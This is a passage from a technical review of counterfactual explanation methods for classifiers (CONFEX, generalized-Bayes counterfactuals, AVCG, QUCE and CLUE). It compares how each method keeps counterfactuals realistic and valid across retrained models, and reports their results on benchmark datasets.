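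The figures for CONFEX-Tree are for the bandwidth that gave the most realistic counterfactuals, so they somewhat favor the method. Making the counterfactuals realistic also put them farther from the original inputs. On German Credit, their average distance was 2.58, compared with 1.69 for the closest class change. But when the settings were very strict (α = 0.01 and a bandwidth of 0.05), every counterfactual for the neural network on California Housing was an outlier, and there were none for the random forest.

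The networks in these tests had only 50 hidden units, and Bilkhoo and colleagues expect the solver to perform poorly on very large models. CONFEX is therefore an alternative to CLUE for tabular data but not yet for images.

### Agreement among several predictors

A counterfactual can also rely on a quirk of one trained model and stop working after retraining. Two papers from 2026 address this by considering many plausible predictors.

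Kinjo (2026), in *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations*, replaces the single best counterfactual with a probability distribution over candidates:

p(x′) ∝ exp(−η ℓ(f(x′), y′)) · exp(−d(x′, x₀))

Here ℓ measures how far the prediction f(x′) is from the desired output y′, and η sets the weight of that loss. The most probable candidate minimises η ℓ + d, which is the formula of Wachter and colleagues. In Bayesian terms, the distance penalty d acts as a prior that depends only on how close a candidate is to the original, so it favours small changes but contains no information about which inputs occur in reality.

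There is more than one way to choose a counterfactual from a distribution. Averaging the candidates works poorly, because the average of several good counterfactuals can fall between them and not be a good counterfactual itself. In a simulation with two features, the average had a squared error of 3.65 relative to the target, compared with 0.43 for the candidate estimated to be most probable.

Kinjo also tested the method on real data, predicting monthly Japanese searches for the manga *One Piece* from the previous month's searches for ten related terms. For each of 106 starting months, the goal was to raise the prediction to a high level. Choosing the candidate with the lowest average loss in the worst 10% of small random disturbances kept predictions near the target after 76% of disturbances, compared with 46% for the most probable candidate. But this more robust choice was also less realistic,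 with the average distance to the nearest real months rising from 36.6 to 44.2.

Kinjo covers several models by averaging their distributions, which can favour a candidate that only one model accepts. Suppose three models have equal weights, η is 1 and two candidates are equally close to the original. One candidate has a loss of 0 for one model and a huge loss for the other two, so it gets a weight of 0.33. The other has a loss of 1.2 for all three, so it gets only e^(−1.2), or 0.30. Kinjo acknowledges that averaging gives no worst-case guarantee and suggests using the largest loss across the models instead. The 0.99 rule of Schut and colleagues is stricter in this respect, since no network in their ensemble can reject the counterfactual outright.

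AVCG, the single-pass generator by Duell and colleagues, learns to satisfy many predictors during training. An encoder turns the original input x and the target class y′ into a distribution over codes z, and a decoder turns a code into a counterfactual x′. Training minimises

−E[log p(y′ | x′, w)] + KL(q(z | x, y′) ‖ p(z)) + λ E[d(x′, x)]

The first term averages the classification loss over many versions w of the predictor, each made by randomly switching off parts of one network. The second keeps the codes near a fixed prior, and the third keeps the counterfactual near the original. A second version of AVCG uses only predictors whose validation loss is close to the lowest.

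This looks like a VAE, but it lacks the term that trains a VAE to reconstruct real inputs. The decoder therefore learns what realistic inputs look like only indirectly, through the distance penalty and the requirement that many predictors agree.

Duell and colleagues checked whether counterfactuals remained valid for five separately trained networks, and compared AVCG with the greedy search of Schut and colleagues:

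| Dataset | Valid for the new networks: AVCG | Valid for the new networks: greedy search | Seconds per counterfactual: AVCG | Seconds per counterfactual: greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 100% | 95% | 0.001 | 0.04 |
| Breast cancer | 100% | 66% | 0.001 | 0.09 |
| Heart disease | 100% | 99.7% | 0.001 | 0.07 |
| Spam | 100% | 77% | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| MNIST | 89% | 25% | 0.001 | 1.33 |
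| CIFAR-10 | 77% | 12% | 0.001 | 1.82 |

AVCG is fast because, like GLAM-CLUE, it does the heavy computation in advance. Its validity is impressive, but none of the nine measures in the paper's tables shows how far the counterfactuals are from the original input. On the income data, the counterfactuals were all at nearly the same average distance from the real examples of the target class (8.32, with a standard deviation of 0.05), and small changes to the original input barely changed them. We would expect these results if the generator gave almost everyone the same typical high-income or low-income profile. Such a profile would stay valid after retraining but explain little about any one person.

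On MNIST, AVCG's IM1 score was 1.22, which means that its counterfactuals, as measured by the autoencoders, were still closer to the original digit's class than to the target class. The greedy search scored 1.34, worse than the 0.98 that Schut and colleagues reported.

### A VAE as a penalty

QUCE avoids the latent search but keeps the VAE. Duell, Seisenberger and colleagues (2024), in *QUCE*, change the input directly by gradient steps that minimise

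−λ₁ log p(y′ | x′) + (λ₂/2) ‖x′ − x₀‖² + λ₃ L_VAE(x′)

L_VAE is a trained VAE's loss on the input x′. It is high if the VAE reconstructs x′ badly or gives it an unlikely code. The paper calls this loss "uncertainty", but it measures how poorly the input fits the VAE's model of the data, not how unsure the classifier is.

The decoder doesn't produce the counterfactual, so it can't blur the result, and reconstruction error can't be mistaken for part of the explanation. However, a VAE can assign a good score to an unfamiliar input, and a search that minimises the score may find such inputs.

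QUCE also adds up the gradients along the path from the original to the counterfactual to show how much each feature contributed to the change in class probability, much as integrated gradients does. Gradients at unrealistic inputs can be erratic, so the whole path should stay close to the data. Duell and colleagues tested this on seven health datasets, five of which contain synthetic cancer records. On the lung-cancer test records, the average VAE loss along the path was 0.82, compared with 1.22 for AGI, an earlier path method. But a straight line to the same counterfactual had a loss of 0.83, and the results for the other datasets were similarly close, so the choice of counterfactual matters far more than the path to it.

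QUCE's counterfactuals had a VAE loss of 0.93 on the lung-cancer test records, compared with 1.95 for DICE and 1.68 for AGI. QUCE minimises this loss, so the comparison favours it. In a test of the feature scores that doesn't use the VAE, the three methods were almost equal, at 0.556, 0.561 and 0.559.

### From class changes to explanations of uncertainty

The methods differ from CLUE in their purpose as well as in how they keep counterfactuals realistic:

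| Method | Goal | Source of realism | What one has to train | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLUE | explain uncertainty | VAE decoder | BNN and VAE | details the VAE can't draw |
| Greedy search | change the class | confidence of an ensemble | ensemble | confidence far from the data |
| DeDUCE | change the class | density of internal features | one specially trained network and a density model | details the features leave out |
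| CONFEX | change the class | held-out examples nearby | one predictor | boxes that are too wide, large models |
| Generalised Bayes | reach a desired output | none beyond closeness | one or more predictors | inputs that are close but unrealistic |
| AVCG | change the class | agreement among predictors, closeness | predictor and generator | similar answers for everyone |
| QUCE | change the class | VAE loss as a penalty | classifier and VAE | unfamiliar inputs with a low VAE loss |

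Several of these methods could explain uncertainty if they were modified slightly. If the model gives a digit equal probability of being a 7 or a 9, one could run the greedy search once for each class and show the user a clear 7 and a clear 9. Replacing the loss ℓ with H in Kinjo's formula would give a distribution over explanations of the uncertainty.

CONFEX may be the best fit. If it accepted any single label instead of a chosen one, it would return the closest input about which the model is certain. It would then not need to balance H against distance, a trade-off that can leave CLUE at the original input or move it further than necessary. None of these papers tests such a version.

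An even simpler way to get a realistic counterfactual is to use a real example. Zhu and colleagues use the nearest training example whose label differs from the prediction. They argue that such counterfactuals are most stable where aleatoric uncertainty is high. However, they measured how far the example is from the input, not whether it stays the same when the input changes slightly.

On ten tabular datasets, higher aleatoric uncertainty usually went with a closer counterfactual. When uncertainty was measured using nearest neighbours, its rank correlation with distance ranged from −0.45 to −0.89. But that measure is high when an input's neighbours have conflicting labels, which means an example with another label is necessarily close. The link was much weaker with the entropy split that CLUE can use. Eight of the ten correlations were negative, the strongest at −0.69, and the other two were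 0.15 and 0.30.

A close example of another class may also fail to explain uncertainty. Where classes overlap, the model may be just as unsure about that example as about the original. Finding an example the model is confident about would then require looking further from the original, and for Ley and colleagues' uncertain 4s this meant much larger changes than GLAM-CLUE made.
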